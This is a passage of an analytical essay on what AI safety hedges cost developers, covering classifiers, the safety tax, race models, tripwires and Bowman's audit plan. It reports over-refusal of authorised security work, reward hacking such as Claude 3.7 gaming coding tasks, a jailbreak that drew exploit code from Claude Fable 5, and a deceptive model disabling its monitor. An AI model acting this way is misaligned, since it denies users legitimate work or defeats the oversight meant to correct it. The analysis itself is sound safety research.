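The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compared their new system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent, but their own rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073 per cent. Compared with that version, the new system reduced refusals by about a third rather than seven-eighths. The evidence for greater robustness is that testers found only one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have expected to find 3.7, but would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance.

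If Anthropic knew that Claude's training would withstand every jailbreak, it could switch off the classifiers. On that model, this would now save about 1 per cent of computing power and prevent at most one refusal in every 2,000 requests, and some of those refusals are of dangerous requests. Anthropic would therefore gain little by dropping this hedge, even if the assumption held.

### Reasoning ability

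Safety training can also make a model less capable. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of this effect in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One set of responses had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, from a dataset called SafeChain, had long reasoning. They then tested the model on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted how often it answered harmful questions.

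| Stage of training | Average accuracy on reasoning tests | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these tests than it was before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still answered three in ten harmful questions.

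The loss also varied between models. On the science questions, SafeChain lowered the score of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by only one point. It lowered the score of another model, LIMO-32B, by eight points and made its answers slightly more harmful, so a developer can lose capability without gaining safety. Huang and colleagues suggested that the DeepSeek model lost little because a closely related model had written the SafeChain examples, and familiar text may disrupt a model less.

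This experiment measures the performance lost to safety training in general, not to hedging. Before safety training, s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of harmful questions, so the researchers were correcting an observed failure rather than guarding against a possible one. No discovery about how models behave would let a developer skip that correction and keep the 7 or 31 points, though better training methods might avoid the loss. The experiment also used a simplified procedure, with about ten minutes of safety training at the end, so its figures are a poor guide to what a large company loses.

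Researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several approaches, such as filtering the safety examples for quality, shortening their reasoning, and freezing the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning while training the rest to refuse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods help but a slight loss remains.

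*SAVeR²* (November 2026) aims to make models safer without any loss. Its method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for responses that a program can check. However, the paper counts only reduced reasoning performance as a loss, so a model that kept its test scores but refused half of its users' legitimate requests would count as having lost nothing.

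A comparison of finished models gives another reason to doubt that the loss is inevitable. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, tested 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. A model can therefore reason at length and still be among the safest tested, though the comparison doesn't measure what each model lost in becoming safe.

### Giving up long-range optimisation

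Some designs hedge by changing what a model can learn. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues address reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by doing something its developers did not want. The hardest cases involve several steps that each look harmless. A design that uses ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) relies on the overseer noticing such a plan, which is a form of the assumption that checking is easier than doing.

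Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for everything that follows from it, so it strengthens any early step that makes a later exploit possible. Farquhar and colleagues' method stops that credit from flowing backwards. It rewards each step with

r<sub>I</sub> + r<sub>A</sub>,

where r<sub>I</sub> is the immediate reward and r<sub>A</sub> is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The model can still learn to take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see why they should. A step that prepares a hidden exploit earns nothing extra, and probably has some cost of its own, so the model has no reason to learn it.

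Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program, and its score depends on how many tests the program passes. Easy tests lead to a score of 10, because any program passes them, and careful tests lead to 6 (these figures are invented). Ordinary training therefore teaches the model to write easy tests. Under Farquhar and colleagues' method, an overseer who rates careful tests at 5 and easy ones at 2 would teach it to write careful ones. But suppose an unfamiliar kind of test would lead to a far better program, and the overseer rates it at 3 because they don't understand it. A model in ordinary training might learn its value by trial and error, while a model trained by Farquhar and colleagues' method would keep writing careful tests.

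The capability loss is therefore the value of good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise, compared with the same model given ordinary training. No single percentage describes this loss, because it is small when the overseer understands the task well and probably grows as models become better than their overseers at predicting what will work. A developer who knew that the reward could not be exploited would have no reason to accept any of it. When the reward is exploitable, comparing scores overstates the loss, because part of the ordinarily trained model's score comes from the exploit. In the example, the model that scores 6 writes a better program than the one that scores 10.

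The method still requires oversight, because a model can exploit a mistake within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an easier problem. A developer can also choose how much of the model's foresight comes from optimisation and how much from approval.

### Refusals of cyber defenders

Some users lose more to refusals than average rates suggest. Computer security is the clearest example, because defenders use the same tools and vocabulary as attackers. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, examined 2,390 real requests from a national competition in which American college students defend computer networks. All the work was authorised, so any refusal was an over-refusal. In results published in March 2026, leading models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening (closing weaknesses before anyone attacks) and 34.3 per cent of requests about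 analysing malicious software.

Many of these refusals were reactions to particular words. The models refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral language. At the lower rate, about 63 per cent of the refusals in the keyword group would not have happened, even with no more information about who was asking. Telling a model that the work was authorised led to more refusals.

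Like the *Safety Tax* experiment, this study measures the effects of ordinary safety training, and nobody designed the refusals as a hedge. They still act as one, because a model that refuses doesn't rely on users being who they say they are, so it stays safe even if they are lying. If developers could verify users' claims about who they are, almost all of the loss measured in this sample would disappear. Verification is also a burden, but each user would bear it once rather than with every request.

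Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that refusals mainly help attackers, because attackers can choose open models with few restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, while most defenders depend on restricted commercial ones. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in less restricted tools. Even so, a refusal protects nobody if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, so the argument is strongest for routine tasks that open models already do well enough.

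### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had relatively few safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had used so far, so the drawbacks of those safeguards can be measured by comparing it with Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to react to some requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only this "safety margin" and nothing dangerous. The margin is a hedge in case the classifier can't tell exactly where danger begins. Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, knowing this would frustrate users.

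When a classifier was triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5. More than 95 per cent of sessions involved no such switch, according to Anthropic's launch announcement (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). In those sessions, Fable 5 performed practically as well as Mythos 5. In the rest, users got Opus 4.8's answer instead of Fable 5's, a smaller loss than a refusal would have been. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, still found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

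Up to 5 per cent of sessions is far more than the 0.05 per cent of requests that the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and the classifiers covered different subjects. But they suggest that the low refusal rate of early 2026 did not hold for a more dangerous model. As a model becomes more capable, mistakes become more harmful, and the developer has to block more of the harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

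Fable 5 had been available for three days when the United States government intervened. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day, after 19 days.

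Those 19 days were lost because the safeguards failed, or seemed to fail, rather than because they made the model less capable, and a developer that hedged less might have lost more. The new classifier that Anthropic trained before the model's return does reduce capability. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often.

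Users seem to have gotten little safety in exchange. When Anthropic repeated the tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. But if its results are right, the new classifier mostly stops Fable 5 from doing what other models do freely, and the classifier's main benefit may have been to reassure the government.

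Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon and the company did not yet have a precise classifier. Waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In Kokotajlo's terms, the company gave up being performance-competitive in biology to be date-competitive in everything else.

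Anthropic later recovered much of the loss. By August, it had rewritten the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, Fable 5 then handed about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to another model. Most of the original loss therefore came from a crude classifier rather than from real uncertainty about whether a question was dangerous. The rest is harder to recover. Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, where the same question can come from a drug developer or a weapon maker, and it accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. Better classifiers won't solve this, because the right answer depends on who is asking, so Anthropic plans to give approved researchers separate access.

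### Time

In November 2026 Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) against theft and to improve the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it.

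The delay hedges against the failure of two assumptions, that Anthropic's existing security would keep thieves out and that its existing alignment methods would work on a more capable model. If the company had known that both assumptions held, it could have started the same training run in November, with no delay.

Amodei called the six-week training delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Work on improving the models' capabilities also lost staff. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from that work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were to follow. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the lost time.

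Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a much smaller figure. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The group's model of AI progress suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably small because research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can apply what it learns once the training run begins.

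The same model predicts larger effects from rules that apply to every new AI system. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A repeated wait delays progress more than a single longer one because it slows the process by which each model helps build the next. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

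The six weeks is how late one training run starts, while the two to three days is how much later the world faces dangerous AI. Anthropic could lose customers to a rival for most of the six weeks and delay the danger by only days. That would be a poor way to slow AI down, given the lost customers, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Lifland's estimate does not measure whether the extra weeks achieved that.

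The commercial cost is also hard to establish. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, pointed out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Investors may also have known already that training could be delayed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a training delay of more than a month in documents it published in October, before selling shares to the public, and warned that such delays could reduce revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

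Nobody outside Anthropic can check how long the delay really was because, as Tech Trenches noted, only the company knew the original starting date and only the company will decide when the work is good enough. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would have slowed it very little. Anthropic probably lost more from an earlier decision to hold back a Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

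## How cost affects whether developers adopt a safety design

The case against hedged designs depends on whether developers would reject them for being less competitive. Critics argue that developers won't use a design that sacrifices too much, so it won't protect anyone. They also argue that if only the most careful developers use it, those developers may lose the lead to less careful ones, who would then build the most powerful systems. Researchers have examined both arguments with mathematical models of how competitors in a race respond to each other.

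### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

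Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other parameter, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is small, a team that drops its precautions can overtake almost any rival.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and the enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6, it scores 0.2. The weaker team would have to reduce its own safety to 0.3 to match that score, and winning would then be worth 0.3 to it. Losing is also worth 0.3, because it means a 60 per cent chance of an outcome the weaker team values at 0.5. So the weaker team has no reason to compete, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If the stronger team were any safer, the weaker one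 would try to overtake it. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
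|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same with half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| The same with skill mattering twice as much (µ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger in the model comes from its assumption that safety slows a team down. If a precaution did not lower a team's score, every team would adopt it in full. The model also assumes that the first system determines the entire outcome and that each team chooses its level of safety once, without influence from customers or laws. The highest figures depend on the extreme assumption that a team regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

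### What one careful developer can achieve

Armstrong and colleagues worked out only cases in which every team follows the same rule, but we can use their assumptions to calculate what happens if one of two teams commits to complete safety. With µ and e both at 1 and no team knowing any capability, the other team's best reply is a safety level of about 0.82 instead of 0.5, because it can win without giving up as much safety. It then wins two-thirds of the time, so the critics are right that the lead passes to the less careful team, but the chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 per cent.

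The promise has to be believable, which is difficult because once the rival has settled on a safety level of 0.82, the careful team would do better by reducing its own to about 0.7. Real developers face the same temptation, and Anthropic has withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause.

A more detailed model gives less hopeful results for unilateral restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies that divide their computing power between serving customers, researching safety and making models more capable. In the main scenario, the companies put half of it into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one company nearly stops that research, its rivals reduce their share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. If a common rule made all three nearly stop, it would fall to 6 per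 cent. One company's restraint therefore achieves about 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the rule would.

Each company in this model races because it bears only part of the danger it creates and wants the commercial reward for arriving early. It would delay another month only if doing so removed 33 times as much danger as companies under a common rule would require. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the factor is about seven. These figures are illustrative because Gan chose the strength of the competition to reproduce an assumed racing speed. But in both models, rivals become more careful when one developer does, so unilateral caution has some effect.

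There is some evidence that people behave this way. *To regulate or not* (2019) modelled a race over many rounds, in which safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a similar game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

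Players did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They responded more to each other than to the level of risk. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just made one. There was weaker evidence that players took more risks when they fell behind. The researchers had not planned these last two comparisons in advance. People playing a short game may also behave differently from companies.

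Theorists disagree about whether a greater shared danger would make developers slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. A developer that waits still suffers if its rival causes a catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out when the developer compares waiting with deploying. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms facing a danger that grows as the more capable firm gets further ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back, and when it is high enough only holding back is stable.

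The models differ in what a pause can achieve. In Tan's model, a race is already under way and the rival will continue even if the other side pauses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can observe and respond to each other, and a pause gives safety research time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable systems, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Leading AI companies do have more capable systems than the ones they release, which makes it harder to rely on the more hopeful result that a pause lets safety research catch up.

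### How much developers will give up

Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce better-rated ones, is the most widely adopted alignment method. It spread because it also made models more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred a model trained this way to GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Omitting the method would have made a developer's product worse, so its wide adoption does not show that developers will accept a loss for safety.

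Other safety measures can also bring commercial benefits. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued that customers already punish unpredictable models, so it is good business to "trade some raw power for reliability and predictability". Amodei described a similar effect in recruitment, in an essay quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, those companies become more interested in the practice.

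These incentives are weakest for hedges against failed assumptions. Customers notice when an agent deletes their files. They also notice when a hedge makes a product slower or more restricted, but they have no way to tell whether the design would withstand a deceptive model that has not yet appeared.

Forecasts of how much developers would sacrifice differ widely. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano expected 5 to 50 per cent of total investment to go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the risks looked significant but subtle, he expected a delay of three to six months. In a typical scenario where things were going badly, he expected one to two years, and thought political and institutional obstacles would make a longer delay difficult.

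Alfour expected only 1 to 5 per cent of investment to go to alignment. He also doubted that it would achieve much, because funders struggle to recognise good alignment research and some of the spending would really be public relations. He and Christiano disagreed partly about whether evidence would change companies' behaviour. Christiano thought companies would slow down if, for example, models in experiments behaved well until they were able to disable their overseer, then succeeded on their first attempt. Alfour thought that experiments would not persuade companies, and that a model in real use would not misbehave until it was powerful enough to succeed.

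A promised percentage can also be smaller than it sounds. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to research on aligning superhuman systems (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). But the promise covered only the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 supply would be just over 1 per cent of its 2027 supply. Delays are easier to compare with the forecasts. Anthropic postponed training by at least six weeks, about half the shortest delay Christiano mentioned.

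### How much delay a leader can afford

In the race model, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the leading American companies are close to each other and, by Amodei's estimate, rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Researchers have mostly measured how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months by October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI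 Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported a British government estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describes this as an estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities.

The gap may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months, because the United States had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips and American companies had made distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If followers depend on distillation, a leader that delays a release also slows its followers, so it can delay for longer than the gap without being overtaken. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation.

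How quickly a safety design uses up a developer's lead depends on whether it causes a single delay or a permanent slowdown. A one-time delay of six weeks halves a three-month lead. A design that slows progress by 10 per cent uses up the whole three months in two and a half years, and one that slows it by 30 per cent does so in ten months. After that, the developer may still be safe, but it no longer builds the most capable systems. Open-weight models make the problem harder because users can remove their safeguards, so no developer can guarantee that a safety design stays in place in them.

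### Reducing the cost

Christiano distinguishes between developers paying the alignment tax and researchers reducing it. Developers need less willingness or outside pressure to adopt a safe design when the tax is smaller.

In the race model, a smaller tax corresponds to a larger µ, because a team gains less by cutting corners. When each team knows only its own capability, raising µ from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 33 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to raise µ beyond directing research towards methods where risk-taking brings little advantage. There may be more room for improvement than that, since engineers removed most of the computing overhead of Anthropic's classifiers within a year. But nobody knows whether researchers can do the same for designs that must withstand a deceptive model.

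### Sharing the cost or the prize

Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams into joint projects. In the table, going from five teams to two reduces the chance of disaster from 83 to 67 per cent when the teams know their own capabilities. A government could also fund a public project, which would not need paying customers and so could use a design that is neither performance-competitive nor cost-competitive. But it would still have to be date-competitive if private or foreign rivals kept developing AI.

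Sharing the prize has a similar effect to reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the race model with an agreement that the winner will share its gains. Tan also finds that developers lose the incentive to deploy too early if they share enough of the gains or are liable for enough of the harm. In Gan's model of three companies, publishing every discovery immediately would also end the race, because no company could get ahead. The model doesn't account for foreign competitors, who would get the discoveries too.

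### Equalising the cost by law

A law can impose the same burden on every competitor it covers, even though it cannot make a design inexpensive. Amodei made this argument in September 2026, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes Amodei's November proposal, which included the 60 to 90-day wait for new models. Developers would also have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block its training or release. Evaluators would work inside the companies.

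The main existing agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does much less. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026. It commits them to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. As Gan points out, it is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Even under a binding safety rule, companies may keep competing with whatever resources the rule leaves them. In Gan's model, when all three companies must spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, they put the remaining 75 per cent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. This leaves no computing power for serving customers, which is unrealistic and happens because the model ignores revenue from them. Still, the result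 shows why a law that requires a safety measure may also need to limit the speed of development.

Lawmakers would also have to decide where the computing power should come from. Gan's paper on allocation finds that taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, whereas taking it from capability research delays them. In its main scenario, which source harms customers less depends on how much of the computing power used for research could serve them once development was finished. If all of it could, customers should give up some computing power now. If none could, delay would harm them less, and capability research should contribute too. In Kokotajlo's terms, taking computing power from customers reduces performance or raises the price, and taking it from research makes systems arrive later.

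### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of these proposals say that established companies want rules that protect them from competition, which economists call regulatory capture. Sacks told Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to slow down without waiting for a law. He argued that their companies were the frontier and that, by their own account, their lead was widening. The race model partly supports him, since a leader with a large lead can take more safety precautions and still stay ahead. But the two companies also compete with each other. Sacks suggested that they agree not to build superintelligence, and dismissed the idea that this would require suspending competition law. Gan thinks antitrust questions remain even for the accord's regular meetings on standards.

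The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would stifle new companies, because only large ones can afford to comply. It also points to financial and family ties between Anthropic and the evaluators Amodei favours. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". He thought many of their safety concerns were sincere, but preferred that public authorities set the rules, as in the European Union's AI Act.

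A rule could equalise costs even if its supporters' motives are suspect. The objection about small companies is stronger, because a fixed cost such as an audit takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Legislators could apply the rules only to the most capable models, but that would exempt weaker competitors that are catching up. The choice of evaluators also matters, because a developer that can influence its own tests bears less of the burden than its rivals.

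A national law also leaves foreign rivals free to continue. If the proposed wait delayed American developers by about two months, in line with Lifland's estimate, and their foreign rivals did not slow down too, they would lose a quarter to half of a lead of four to eight months.

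## How a tripwire protects a design that relies on an assumption

A developer with a lead of only a few months has good reason to choose a design that barely reduces its competitiveness while the design's assumption holds. That choice is safe only if the tripwire detects that the assumption is failing early enough for the developer to respond.

### The parts of a tripwire

A complete tripwire has five parts. For the developer whose model writes and runs software, they might be:

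- *Assumption:* a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can recognise harmful actions.
- *Indicator:* every week, staff give the monitor 50 examples of known misbehaviour and count how many it catches.
- *Threshold:* the monitor catches fewer than 90 per cent.
- *Response:* a named manager withdraws the model's wide permissions within a day.
- *Fallback:* the model works only on low-risk systems, and engineers review every consequential change.

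The developer needs to decide in advance what counts as a failure and what to fall back on. A manager who has to define failure after seeing a disappointing result, with a product launch approaching, will be tempted to decide that the result doesn't count. Without a prepared fallback, the only response is to switch the model off, and few managers will do that because of one ambiguous measurement. AI companies' capability thresholds are another example of a tripwire, where the assumption is that a model lacks some dangerous ability.

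Because the indicator is based on a sample, it will sometimes be wrong. If the monitor catches 95 per cent of misbehaviour, a test with 50 examples will still put it below the threshold in about 4 per cent of weeks, or about two false alarms a year. If the monitor has deteriorated to 85 per cent, the test will miss the decline in 22 per cent of weeks. With 200 examples, false alarms fall to about 0.1 per cent of weeks and misses to under 3 per cent. A developer can therefore make the tripwire more reliable by testing more examples, provided that they resemble the failures that will occur.

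### Detection time and response time

A tripwire protects a design only if

detection time + response time < time from the assumption's failure to serious harm.

Detection time includes the wait for the next measurement and the time people need to agree on what the result means. Suppose a developer tests every eight weeks, takes two weeks to analyse the result and decide, and needs four more to bring the fallback into service. Switching to the fallback then takes between six and 14 weeks from the moment the assumption fails, depending on when in the cycle that happens. If serious harm follows 12 weeks after the failure, the tripwire works three times out of four. Testing every four weeks or keeping the fallback ready for immediate use would reduce the maximum to ten weeks, so the tripwire would always work, but either change costs money even while the assumption holds.

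The developer can also set the threshold so that the tripwire triggers before the assumption fails. Suppose the design is safe as long as the monitor catches at least 80 per cent of misbehaviour, and this rate never falls by more than 3 points a month. Over 14 weeks it could fall by about 10 points, so the threshold has to be 90 per cent. This calculation requires a limit on how quickly things can get worse, which engineers who design aircraft and vehicles can often establish.

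### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, a machine has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify is safe, and a simpler baseline controller that engineers have verified. A decision module lets the advanced controller run and switches to the baseline when necessary. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe from then on. The decision module has to switch while the machine is still in such a state, so it may have to switch long before anything has visibly gone wrong.

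*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. Even with hard braking, a car at that speed needs roughly 420 feet to stop. If the decision module checks the distance once a second, the car can travel another 147 feet between checks, so the module has to switch to braking about 570 feet from the wall. Engineers commonly set this extra margin by multiplying the fastest possible rate of change by the time between checks.

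Response time matters as much as detection. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and radioed repeatedly, but the student could not respond. An automatic system, which had left the pilot in control until then, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

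Such a system therefore loses little capability, because the advanced controller can take any action in states from which the system can safely recover. The guarantee also does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can replace the controller without repeating the safety proof. Both features would be very attractive in AI, where developers replace their models every few months.

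But the guarantee depends on things that AI developers don't have. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that how well a decision module can time the switch to the baseline controller depends on how well engineers have mapped the recoverable states. No one can calculate an equivalent map for a language model. If a model has already put flawed code into a thousand systems, for example, restoring its predecessor may not help much. The baseline controller and the decision module must also work correctly at every step. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can disable them and leave the machine unprotected. A deceptive model with wide permissions might disable its monitor on purpose.

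Simplex also needs a rule for switching back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module waits until the machine has had time to stabilise under the safer controller. An AI developer would need a similar rule, because otherwise the pressure to restore the more profitable system would determine when the fallback ends.

### Putting up Bumpers

Bowman's plan, in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, applies tripwires to the training of a model. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train the model in the usual way and audit it at several points, using many methods at once. Some methods test its behaviour and others inspect its internal workings. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developers:

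1. look for the cause, for example by reading training logs or testing saved versions of the model from different stages;
2. rewind the training as far as necessary;
3. change whatever seems to have caused the problem, and train again.

They repeat this until the audits find nothing, then release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears after release, they go back to looking for the cause. If training keeps failing in the same way, they change plans.

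Anthropic has used a tripwire on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found that the model was gaming its coding tasks. Changes to the training partly fixed the problem, and Anthropic released the model even though it still took some shortcuts.

The plan rests mainly on the premise that if a model of roughly human-expert ability is misaligned enough to cause irreparable harm, some known technique should be able to show this in time. Bowman adds three premises to explain why developers should give the plan priority: ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model; existing techniques can probably produce an aligned one, at least under good conditions; and theory will not advance quickly enough to predict which a particular training run will produce. The plan is therefore hedged against a bad training run, but it relies on the audits to recognise one.

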